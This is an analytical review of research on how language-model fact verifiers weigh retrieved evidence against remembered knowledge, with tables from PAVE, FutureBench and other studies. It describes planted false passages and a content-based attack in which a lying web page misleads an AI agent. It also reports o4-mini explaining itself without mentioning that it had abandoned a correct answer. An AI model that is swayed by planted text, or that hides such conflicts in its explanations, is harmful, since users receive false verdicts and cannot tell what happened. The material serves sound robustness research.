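*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) brought the method to fact-checking with a dataset called VitaminC. It pairs each claim with two nearly identical sentences that lead to different verdicts. Most of the pairs come from real Wikipedia edits. In one, the earlier version of a sentence put global sales of the Prius at 4.7 million, and the later version put them at 5.264 million. The earlier sentence supports the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million and the later one refutes it, although neither was false when it was written.

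Real edits mostly concern facts that change. About 47 percent of them alter a number, according to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), which reuses VitaminC to test claims about quantities. To cover facts that change less often, annotators edited FEVER sentences by hand, which is how the Tim Roth pairs were made. These edits account for a third of VitaminC's 488,904 claim-evidence pairs.

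An ALBERT model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict on 56 percent of FEVER claims when it received the contrasting sentence. When Schuster and colleagues added VitaminC to the training data, the figure rose to 86 percent. Both versions started from the same pre-trained model and so with the same general knowledge. The difference suggests that whether a model responds to changed evidence depends a great deal on how it learns to use evidence, apart from how much it remembers.

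Not all of the 44 percent of verdicts that stayed the same are cases of memory overriding the evidence. The experiment did not record what verdict the model would have given without evidence. A model trained on FEVER can also rely on the wording of the claim, and it might miss a small edit or fail to work out that 5.264 million is more than 5 million.

### Coherent passages are more persuasive

Xie and colleagues suspected that models in earlier studies had stuck to their remembered answers because the altered passages made little sense. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote a short background passage to support its answer. The researchers then chose a conflicting answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One such passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France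 and cites a royal palace and a government website as evidence.

Two checks removed weak examples. A separate model confirmed that each passage supported its intended answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the tested model changed its answer after reading its own background passage. The model's answers to the remaining questions seemed stable.

Models were more likely to abandon their original answers when the false evidence was a written passage than when it was made by simple substitution. In one substituted passage, London was the capital of the United States and had the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The three closed models in particular tended to keep their original answers on substituted passages. When two written passages contradicted the model's memory and none supported it, the memorization ratio on questions about people, places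 and works was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT, 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and no more than 15.8 percent for any model.

The same test on true-or-false questions is closer to a verifier's task. Six of the eight models kept their original answers less than 20 percent of the time, but Vicuna-33B did so 32.1 percent of the time and Vicuna-7B 44.9 percent. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which models kept their answers despite the written passages. Most involved common-sense facts that are hard to override, or passages that did not directly contradict the model's answer.

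Coherence is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The written passages also included arguments and supporting details for the false answer, while the substituted passages still contained clues to the true one. A model that answers "Washington D.C." when given a passage about the Washington Monument may be using that passage.

Models were harder to persuade when the passages they were given contradicted each other. Given one passage for each answer, GPT-4 chose the answer from its memory 65.4 percent of the time. It still did so 50.3 percent of the time when two passages contradicted its memory and one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias and found that it was stronger for well-known subjects. On the most popular ones, GPT-4 chose the answer from its memory about 80 percent of the time.

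Models may have preferred the passages that agreed with their memory partly because of writing style. Each model wrote its own agreeing passage, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing one. ChatGPT, which wrote both of its passages, showed no preference for its memory, choosing it 43.0 percent of the time. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B chose its remembered answer 33.3 percent of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8 percent when it came last. GPT-4's figures barely changed with the order, so order can't explain its preference for memory.

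### Testing verifiers in both directions

If a test supplies only false evidence, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads, as Wu and colleagues point out. The experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier avoids this problem by supplying both correct and false evidence. They call the method PAVE, for Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation.

They took 10,866 claims from QuanTemp, a collection of claims about numbers, and from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They asked seven models to judge each claim ten times without evidence, at a setting that allowed some randomness in the answers. They counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict all ten times, and as uncertain otherwise. They excluded claims on which a model declined to give a verdict.

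The correction rate (CR) is the share of wrong prior verdicts that the model corrected when it received gold evidence. The persistence rate (PR) is the share of correct prior verdicts that the model kept when it received false evidence.

GPT-4o created the false evidence by either replacing the important entities in the gold evidence or writing a new passage that contradicted it. Most models resisted the new passages less well than the entity substitutions, with Llama 3 8B the exception. The largest reported difference was a 56 percent drop in persistence for Mistral-7B. These results broadly agree with what Xie and colleagues found in question answering.

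The two rates combine into a margin:

Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

The term 1 − PR is the share of right verdicts that false evidence overturned. A positive margin means correct evidence fixed wrong verdicts more often than false evidence overturned right ones. The table gives the rates in percent and the margin that Sun and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | CR, confident | CR, uncertain | PR, confident | PR, uncertain | Reported margin |
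|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.75 | 66.99 | 71.70 | 44.05 | +0.235 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 43.65 | 60.02 | 56.33 | 48.50 | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 42.76 | 58.57 | 49.43 | 48.84 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.75 | 47.37 | 50.59 | 60.82 | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.36 | 27.26 | 71.59 | 55.76 | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.73 | 57.59 | 40.23 | 25.33 | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.80 | 40.16 | 29.95 | 33.00 | −0.661 |

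The reported margin is the sum of two margins, one for confident and one for uncertain claims. For DeepSeek-V3 they are:

Confident: 0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1 = 0.1245

Uncertain: 0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1 = 0.1104

They add up to 0.2349, which rounds to +0.235. For Llama 3 8B, the confident margin is −0.3925 and the uncertain margin is −0.2684, which add up to −0.661. The sum can range from −2 to 2, so a reader who expects a scale from −1 to 1 will think the differences are larger than they are.

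Adding the margins also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Only about 7 percent of DeepSeek-V3's prior verdicts were uncertain, yet they account for almost half of its score. If we pool all the claims before calculating the margin, DeepSeek-V3 gets about +0.14 and Llama 3 8B about −0.36. Most of the ranking stays the same, but Mistral-7B moves ahead of Qwen3-32B.

### A margin does not measure override

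A verifier that always ignores the evidence never corrects a wrong verdict and never loses a right one, so its CR is 0 and its PR is 1. One that always follows the evidence has a CR of 1 and a PR of 0. Both have a margin of zero, because the margin measures how well a model distinguishes good evidence from bad. We need the separate rates to see which source the model followed.

False evidence overturned about 70 percent of Llama 3 8B's confident right verdicts, while correct evidence fixed about 31 percent of its confident wrong ones. Sun and colleagues describe the model as stubborn, along with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, because all three often kept wrong verdicts despite correct evidence. That description doesn't fit Llama 3 8B well, because a model that simply relied on its memory would also have kept most of its right verdicts when given false evidence.

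A difference in the quality of the evidence could produce this pattern. Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write convincing passages in favour of the wrong verdict, whereas the gold evidence is real text that may address the claim only loosely. One claim in the data says that Mitt Romney gave Massachusetts government health care that was bankrupting the state. The correct label is false, but the gold evidence printed with the claim says only that Romney signed a landmark health care law and that many people see it as a blueprint for federal legislation. It doesn't mention the state's finances, so a model that had wrongly supported the claim from memory could interpret the passage correctly and still have no reason to change its verdict.

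The false evidence doesn't always mislead as intended, either. Three human annotators checked 100 examples and judged that 88 percent did. In the rest, a model could keep its correct verdict without having to resist misleading evidence. Entity substitution can cause this problem by changing too many details. In one of the paper's illustrations, the claim and the original evidence are about American airstrikes in Yemen in 2025, but the altered evidence describes a campaign in Oman in 2026. This doesn't refute the claim, because both campaigns could have happened.

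### Confident errors are harder to correct

The best sign of override in the data is that models corrected fewer of their confident errors than of their uncertain ones. If the evidence alone decided the verdict, it shouldn't matter how consistently a model had given the wrong answer beforehand. But GPT-4o-mini corrected 24.73 percent of its confident errors and 57.59 percent of its uncertain ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40.75 and 66.99 percent. The difference was between 9 and 18 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 8B.

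These rates are more reliable than the odds Sun and colleagues derive from them, because several of the printed odds don't match the rates. For instance, a correction rate of 57.59 percent corresponds to odds of about 1.36, but the table gives 0.345.

Mistral-7B is the exception, with 26.36 and 27.26 percent. Its confident errors made up less than 1 percent of its prior verdicts, so the first figure is based on few claims. Only 14.74 percent of its verdicts from memory were right, although guessing between two labels would give about 50 percent. Something other than missing knowledge probably affected its answers, such as a strong tendency towards one label on this prompt.

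Small groups are also a concern for the models with the largest differences. Uncertain errors made up only 2.57 percent of GPT-4o-mini's prior verdicts and 3.68 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. For Phi-4 and Gemini-2.5-flash, each kind of error made up at least 19 percent of verdicts, so their smaller differences of about 16 points are based on many more claims.

### What else could explain the difference

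Part of the difference follows from how Sun and colleagues define confidence. Suppose a model judges a claim correctly in four runs out of ten. If we take one of its wrong verdicts and ask again without any evidence, it has a 40 percent chance of getting the claim right. For a confident error, the model gave the wrong verdict in every run, so asking again will rarely change it. A verifier that ignored its evidence would therefore appear to correct many uncertain errors and almost no confident ones.

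Such a verifier would still be answering from memory, so the sign of override remains. But the evidence may not account for all of the 57.59 percent. A fairer comparison would involve testing the uncertain claims again without evidence and subtracting the verdicts that became right anyway.

The claims in the two groups may also differ in difficulty. A model may be confidently wrong about a claim because the claim is worded misleadingly, in which case the evidence could be hard to interpret as well. Sorting claims by confidence also changes the mix of claims, at least among those the models judged correctly. Sun and colleagues report that most of the models' confident right verdicts were refutations, while 71 percent of GPT-4o-mini's uncertain right verdicts were "support".

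An additional experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of claims matters. It tested Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B on 3,000 health claims from the PUBHEALTH dataset, this time with more than two possible labels. Both models corrected confident errors more often than uncertain ones. Phi-4 corrected 60.53 percent of its confident errors and 55.29 percent of its uncertain ones, while Llama 3 8B corrected 73.59 and 55.39 percent. On the main set of claims, Llama 3 8B had corrected only 30.80 percent of its confident errors, and confidence alone can't explain a reversal this large.

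The prompt told the models to decide "based on the provided information and your internal knowledge", so it allowed them to keep a verdict from memory. Because they could answer only "support" or "refute", they could not report that the evidence was inconclusive. The results therefore show how models weigh evidence against memory when they may use both. A verifier told to judge only from the evidence might behave differently.

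Finally, a model may fail to correct its verdict because it misread the evidence. QuanTemp's claims require models to compare quantities, periods and statistics, and a model that makes an arithmetic mistake will often return its original verdict.

A better test would hold the claim and the evidence fixed. Researchers could find claims on which one model is confidently wrong and another of similar ability is undecided, give both models the same passage that people have confirmed settles the claim, and compare how often each reaches the right verdict. The difficulty of the claims could then not explain a difference between the models.

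### Confidence in question answering

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect of confidence using a different method. Their test, ClashEval, contains 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its answer from memory. On all six kinds of question, models adopted the document's answer less often when that probability was high.

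This result avoids one of the problems with PAVE. If a document gives a false dose of 45 mg and the model repeats it, we can be fairly sure the figure came from the document, because the model would be unlikely to produce the same number by chance if asked again. With only two possible verdicts, chance agreement is common. Confidence still depends partly on the question, since models tend to be surer of well-known facts. But having a strong memory of a fact largely means knowing it well, so this overlap weakens the explanation less.

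ClashEval reports a much lower rate of models rejecting correct evidence than PAVE does. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, ClashEval's six models kept their original answers in 4 to 7 percent of cases. Llama 3 8B adopted the correct answer 79.3 percent of the time. In PAVE, the same model corrected about 34 percent of its wrong verdicts overall.

The evidence is probably one reason for the contrast. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write each question from a document that contained the answer, so a model could usually copy the answer from the document. A verifier has to judge whether a passage supports a claim that someone else wrote, and the passage may not address the claim directly. ClashEval also includes news questions that the models could not have answered from training, so some of their wrong answers from memory were little more than guesses and easy to override.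 The contrast makes it unlikely that strong reliance on memory explains all of PAVE's low correction rates.

In ClashEval, when the document was false and the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time. Claude Opus, a model from the same period, did so 31.3 percent of the time. Both models adopted correct answers from documents about 90 percent of the time, so Claude Opus rejected more false answers without rejecting more correct ones.

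### How closely the tests resemble real evidence

In all these experiments, the researchers decide how often memory and evidence conflict. A deployed verifier will encounter conflicts at some other rate, and most of the false evidence it receives won't come from a program that swaps names. Hagström and colleagues collected real claims and web passages in a dataset called DRUID, which is closer to actual use. The claims come from seven fact-checking sources that cover subjects such as science and politics and places such as India, Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland. Human annotators labelled 5,490 of the claim-passage pairs for relevance and stance.

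Many of these passages took no side, and conflicts with memory were less common than in artificial tests. PAVE found that false evidence overturned about 70 percent of Llama 3 8B's confident correct verdicts, but for these reasons we can infer little from that about how often such a verifier would be misled in practice. We would also need to know how often its searches return false passages, and how many of those take a clear position.

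Artificial evidence can distort the results in either direction. A clumsy substitution gives a model good reason to keep its verdict, so it can exaggerate override. Hagström and colleagues saw movement away from artificial refuting evidence, which is consistent with this. A passage that GPT-4o has written to be convincing may have the opposite effect, making a model seem to follow evidence more readily than it would with an ordinary web page.

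VitaminC's real revisions avoid both problems, because people wrote each version of the sentence for Wikipedia's readers. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* extracts 5,227 pairs in which a changed number alone reverses the verdict on a claim. However, each piece of evidence is a single sentence, and the median length is 26 words. A verifier that searches the web has to find such a sentence among longer passages, some of which may repeat the old figure.

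## Whether a verifier should overrule its evidence

Suppose a verifier is checking the claim that Queen formed in London. It remembers that the band did, but then reads a passage that says Manchester. Some researchers would count "refuted" as the right verdict, and others would count it as an error. They disagree about source priority, the rule for which source to follow when memory and evidence conflict. A developer can write such a rule into the prompt, and a model can also learn one in training.

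### Opposite scores for the same answer

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep to the text they receive. In one task, the passage contains a false statement, and a model gets the point only if its answer follows that statement. In another, the passage leaves out the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In the third, documents disagree, and the model should report the conflict. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests that includes FaithEval, applies the same rules. *HalluLens* (2025) treats FaithEval as a test of hallucination and describes falling back on common knowledge as a failure, so a true answer can count as a hallucination.

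*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses the opposite rule. Only the true answer counts as correct, even when the passage gives a false one. A model that always followed the passage would get full marks on FaithEval's false passages and none on FutureBench's.

A model could do well on both tests if each prompt stated whether to follow the passage or the model's memory. But Lai and Huang score answers the same way even when the prompt tells the model to prefer the passage, so a model that obeys such a prompt loses marks. Their error rate measures how often a false answer would reach a user, not how often a model disobeys.

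Training can also push a model towards or away from following the text it is given. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses entity substitution to create a dataset of false passages. It labels the answer that matches the altered passage as "faithful" and offers it as the training target. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, report that making a model more factual can make it follow supplied text less closely.

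### The case for following the evidence

The argument for always following the evidence is that a reader can open a cited passage and compare it with the claim, but can't inspect a model's memory in this way. If a fact-check is useful only when its readers can check it, then the verdict should rest on the evidence alone, and a verifier without sufficient evidence should answer "not enough information" even when it remembers the answer. Deng and colleagues build this ideal into their deletion test, and Ming and colleagues warn that unsupported information can erode users' trust.

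The rule also makes errors easier to trace. Pavlíček and colleagues keep the evidence behind every verdict so they can tell whether the search failed to find a passage or the verifier failed to use it. These failures would be harder to tell apart if some verdicts came from memory.

The retrieved evidence may be false. A verifier that follows it will then return a false verdict, and a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong, because the cited source supports the verdict.

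Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* how far models will go in accepting such evidence. They began with 203 questions about whether a medical treatment produces better, worse or similar outcomes compared with an alternative, each paired with clinical trial reports. They replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The altered trials appeared to test things like bowling balls, heroin and mustard gas.

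The nine models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Each could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". When the models were given the altered questions without the trials, they answered "uncertain" more often than with them, so they could detect to some degree that the treatments were implausible. With the trials in the prompt, they mostly gave the answers that had been correct for the real treatments. Even when a prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points.

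The models' written reasoning also rarely included objections. For toxic substances, up to 80 percent of the outputs produced with evidence gave no indication of a problem. One response calculated the results for "the ladder arm" of a trial as if a ladder were an ordinary treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

A defender of the rule can reply that the models answered the question they received, which began "Given these studies", and the altered studies did report those results. On this view, "supported" means only that the evidence supports the claim, and another part of the system should decide which sources to admit. Mo and colleagues don't say how models should respond to every false passage, and they accept that following the supplied text is usually desirable.

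This reply is reasonable only if another part of the system checks the sources and readers take "supported" in the narrow sense. Someone who asks whether a drug works and sees "supported" next to a trial will probably conclude that the drug works.

### The case for weighing both sources

Some people want the verifier to weigh its memory against the evidence because retrieved text can be wrong, and is sometimes planted deliberately. They argue that a model's memory often contains enough information to detect such errors. If so, a verifier that ignores its memory will make mistakes it could have avoided.

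In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that an attacker can mislead an AI agent simply by lying. For example, a website might falsely promise to refund 90 percent of the price of an airline ticket after three days, and an agent looking for cheap flights might believe it. Much security research looks for hidden commands in web pages, such as an order to send money to a stranger, but a filter for commands would miss this lie because the page contains none.

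He tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document. The models had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Claude Sonnet 4 did best but still included 61.7 percent of the documents, while GPT-4.1 included 90.0 percent. GPT-4.1 included only 45.0 percent when it was given a fact-check of the document, 25.0 percent when it was given a warning about the document's source, and 6.7 percent when it was given both.

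However, Schlichtkrull points out that true and false claims generally look alike, and he recommends searching for further evidence and investigating who wrote the document. He doesn't conclude that models should trust their memories. The danger of planted text is therefore a better reason to read more sources than to let a model's memory overrule the evidence.

Whether memory should win also depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose there are two possible verdicts. Let a be the share of claims for which memory gives the right verdict, b the share for which the evidence does, and x the share for which both do. In a conflict exactly one of them is right, so the shares of all claims are:

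Memory right and evidence wrong = a − x

Evidence right and memory wrong = b − x

When memory and evidence conflict, memory is the better guess only if it is right more often than the evidence overall. For example, suppose memory is right on 80 percent of claims, the evidence is right on 95 percent, and their errors are independent. Then both are right on 76 percent of claims, memory alone on 4 percent, and the evidence alone on 19 percent. A verifier that always followed its memory would get about 83 percent of the conflicts wrong.

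These are averages, and the case for weighing memory against evidence depends on the differences between claims. A model may be almost certain to know where a famous band formed, while the retrieved page comes from an anonymous blog. A verifier that could judge how reliable its memory and the evidence are for each claim would do better than one with a fixed rule.

A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to when it should overrule the evidence. The PAVE experiment found that models often kept confident but wrong verdicts after seeing correct evidence. And when memory decides the verdict, the reader has nothing to check. Someone who favors weighing memory against evidence might answer that memory can be useful without deciding the verdict. The model could use it to identify suspicious passages, and the system could then spend its time and money on checking those. Schlichtkrull puts cheap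 checks of this kind at the start of his proposed process, and mentions earlier work on discarding documents that the model is highly confident are false.

### Telling a model which source to trust

FutureBench tests what happens when a prompt says which source takes priority. Lai and Huang used 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 are linked to events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

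For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. The true passage supports the right answer, the false one supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient one leaves the answer out. The researchers also asked each model every question without a passage, to see which ones it could answer from memory.

The two main prompts are called Baseline and Verify. Baseline tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if they conflict. Verify tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it isn't. But Verify also tells the model to base its answer primarily on the passage, and to use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

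The table gives the results for the earlier events, in percent. Each pair of figures shows Baseline, then Verify.

| Model | False answers adopted | Correct answers with true passages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9, 86.8 | 77.4, 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8, 86.8 | 82.9, 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1, 91.6 | 84.2, 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7, 74.8 | 92.3, 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9, 87.0 | 85.8, 64.2 |

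Asking the models to check the passage made them adopt more false answers. In one case, Joe Biden had nominated Xavier Becerra as health secretary in December 2020, but the passage named Julian Castro. o4-mini kept its correct answer under Baseline but switched to "Julian Castro" under Verify. A fluent passage that directly answers the question can pass a check for relevance and consistency even when it is false.

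Of the 599 false answers that GPT-5.1 gave under Verify but not under Baseline, 552 replaced correct answers. The rate at which it adopted false answers rose by 37.3 percentage points on questions it could answer without a passage and by 13.9 points on the rest.

When given true passages, the models lost correct answers mostly by abstaining. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers, 536 of them by abstaining. Some of those abstentions may have been justified, because a program had checked only that each true passage contained the right answer, and a passage can mention the right name without making clear that it answers the question.

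The true passages may have stated their answers less clearly than the false ones. Under Verify, GPT-5.1 accepted the answer in 74.8 percent of the false passages but gave the right answer for only 62.5 percent of the true ones. It already knew most of the right answers, so if both kinds of passage had supported their answers equally well, it should have done at least as well with the true ones. Part of its fall from 92.3 to 62.5 percent may therefore be due to the test materials.

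### Checking and priority are separate instructions

On the later events, the models rarely answered correctly without a passage, and Verify had mixed effects. The rate at which they adopted false answers rose by 13.7 points for o4-mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and fell by 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, 10.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.0 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 of these later questions to separate the two parts of Verify. Passage-first tells the model to prefer the passage, without asking for a check. Soft tells it to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and prefer that knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table gives the percentage of false answers adopted.

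| Model | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.5 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 97.0 |
| o4-mini | 69.0 | 82.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 |

Every model adopted the most false answers when told to prefer the passage without checking it. Under Verify, which told models to check the passage, adoption was lower by between 1.8 points (o4-mini) and 17.5 points (Llama 4 Maverick). The instruction to prefer the passage therefore seems to have led models to adopt more false answers.

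The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the prompts differ in other ways. For example, when the passage is insufficient, Passage-first lets a model answer from memory, while Verify tells it to abstain. The lower adoption under Verify may come from that instruction rather than from any checking. Lai and Huang also didn't run Passage-first on the earlier events, where Verify had done the most harm.

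They then used a prompt called Adversarial-Aware to tell the models that the passage may be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge takes precedence. On the earlier events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with false ones under Verify. For the other four models, it restored 82.5 to 94.7 percent. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline.

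This is good evidence that the models still had the right answers and that the prompt determined whether they used them. It's weaker evidence that giving memory priority does no harm, because Baseline already instructs a model to give the answer it believes, so both prompts in the comparison favour memory. Another such prompt, Knowledge-Anchor, instructs the model to answer from memory first and keep that answer if the evidence conflicts with it. With Knowledge-Anchor, o4-mini adopted 84.1 percent of the false answers on the 902 later questions, slightly more than with Baseline.

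Memory also offers little protection when a model doesn't know the answer. Under Adversarial-Aware, GPT-5.1 adopted 12.9 percent of the false answers to earlier questions it could answer unaided and 54.1 percent of those to earlier questions it couldn't. On the 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted 75.2 percent of the false answers under Adversarial-Aware, compared with 95.6 percent under Verify. Both prompts reduced its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points from Baseline.

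These experiments use question answering, so the results may not apply to a verifier that has to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Each question comes with a single passage and no information about its source, although a real system could use other documents and the publisher's record. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and also classified the models' answers. GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, agreed with 92.0 percent of the classifications in a sample of 200, but no human checked the classifications.

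### The case for using memory alone

Others argue that a system can often check claims from memory, without retrieved evidence. In their view, models store many facts, and a model's internal signals can help distinguish true claims from false ones. They add that searching takes time and can return irrelevant or misleading text.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using the small open models Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Some methods prompt the model for a verdict, while others use the probabilities it assigns to the words of the claim or read its hidden states.

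Their own method, INTRA, reads hidden states. The model processes the claim through a series of layers, and each layer l produces a hidden state for every token. INTRA takes a weighted average of these, hₗ, with weights learned in training. A simple classifier turns each average into a probability that the claim is true:

pₗ = σ(Wᵀhₗ)

Here W is a set of learned weights and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. INTRA then combines the results from the middle layers, which are layers 11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B:

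INTRA = Σ βₗ q(pₗ) + b

The function q puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, β sets how much each layer counts, and b is a constant. The researchers trained INTRA on claims derived from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. They tested it on other PopQA claims and on the eight remaining sets.

They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 50. For comparison, they gave each model the top five snippets from a Google search. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 included to show what a much larger model can do from memory.

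| Claims | Llama asked for a verdict | INTRA on Llama | Llama with search snippets | GPT-4.1 from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From PopQA | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Real claims (AVeriTeC) | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| Real claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Average of all nine sets | 74.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

Across all three models and nine sets, INTRA scored 73.3 and the search-based method 77.5. The two matched on average for Llama, but that tie depends on the PopQA claims, the only kind INTRA was trained on. Without them, INTRA averaged 76.2 and search 78.3. INTRA was faster in a timing test on Ministral, taking about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with about 0.95 seconds for search.

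The gap is largest on X-Fact, whose claims most resemble the ones fact-checkers work on. Most of the other sets consist of simple statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" or of claims written by language models. On X-Fact, search snippets raised Llama's score from 51.9, barely better than guessing, to 73.3. Some of those snippets may have come from published fact-checks of the same claims, which would overstate how much search helps with new claims.

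GPT-4.1 did slightly better on AVeriTeC from memory than Llama did with search. This supports the view that a strong model's memory is valuable for fact-checking, though GPT-4.1 may have seen fact-checks of those claims in training. The researchers didn't report results for GPT-4.1 with search snippets, so the experiment can't show whether search would have improved its performance.

Even when a model's score from memory is accurate, a reader who is told that a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true can't see why, and can't tell whether the fact has changed since the model was trained. Vazhentsev and colleagues partly answer this objection by presenting their approach as a complement to search.

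*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly proposes that a model search only when its confidence is low. It compares models with human fact-checkers, who recall what they know before they consult other sources. The proposal would save searches, but a model that is confidently wrong would never retrieve the evidence that could correct it. A user might accept that risk in a tool that sorts thousands of posts for human review, but probably not in one that publishes verdicts.

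### How the task changes the right answer

Sun, Bai and Dredze argue in *Task Matters* (2025) that no single balance between memory and evidence suits every task. They started with questions that have two or more acceptable answers according to published sources, and found which answer each model consistently favoured. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, or contradicted it either plausibly or absurdly. One absurd passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

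The same conflicts between passage and memory had different effects depending on the task. They hardly mattered when a model copied a sentence from the passage, but they mattered a great deal when it had to answer from only one of the two sources. When GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models, had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. When it had to answer from memory alone, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with passages that agreed with its memory, 71.8 percent with absurd contradictions, and 33.7 percent with plausible ones.

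The same model relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the passage in the other, despite being told which to use. In the memory task, "accuracy" means giving the answer the model had favoured earlier. The plausible alternative came from a real source and was also acceptable, so the lower score shows that the model failed to follow the instruction, not necessarily that its answer was false.

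Adding an explanation to the prompt of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief improved the answers when the model was supposed to follow the passage, but made them worse when it was supposed to rely on memory.

Whether a fact-checking model should overrule its evidence depends on the task. A tool that checks a summary against a report should follow the report, even where it is wrong, because the user wants to know whether the two match. A newsroom checking a viral post wants to know what happened, so a false passage shouldn't determine the verdict. FaithEval's rule for false passages suits the first task, and FutureBench's suits the second.

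Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that memory can affect a model that grades other models. In one example, a passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil as a remedy. The expected answer to whether most toothaches can be treated at home was "yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders less than they agreed with one another. A benchmark meant to reward faithfulness to false text can therefore penalise that faithfulness if it uses such a judge.

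### Reporting the conflict

A verifier can report a conflict between its evidence and its memory alongside the verdict. It could return "refuted" for the claim that Queen formed in London, cite the Manchester passage, and add that the passage contradicts the model's memory. The verdict would still rest on evidence the reader can inspect, and the reader would know to look for another source.

Current systems often do not allow this. *CoVer* (2026), a method for verifying claims when documents disagree, identifies conflicts between sources and between parts of a claim, but still outputs one of the three usual verdicts. By contrast, *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for uses that include legal work, tests only the FaithEval tasks in which the right response is "unknown" or a report of the conflict. It leaves out the disputed task that rewards a false answer.

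However, models may fail to notice or mention a conflict. In one task, Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models two passages with opposing answers and expected them to present both. When both answers were plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 and the weakest model 41.2, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra answers. Lai and Huang asked o4-mini to explain itself in 31 selected cases where it had abandoned a correct answer. The prompt told it to state what it knew and say whether the passage agreed. It gave the false answer again in 27 cases, and its explanations did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict.

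Developers could detect the conflict without relying on the model to report it. They could ask for a verdict without the evidence, ask again with it, and have ordinary software compare the two labels. This requires an extra request and will miss cases in which the model has no stable prior verdict. A wrong memory would also raise false alarms about good evidence, but giving the reader an extra source to check is less harmful than giving them the wrong verdict that a mistaken override would produce.

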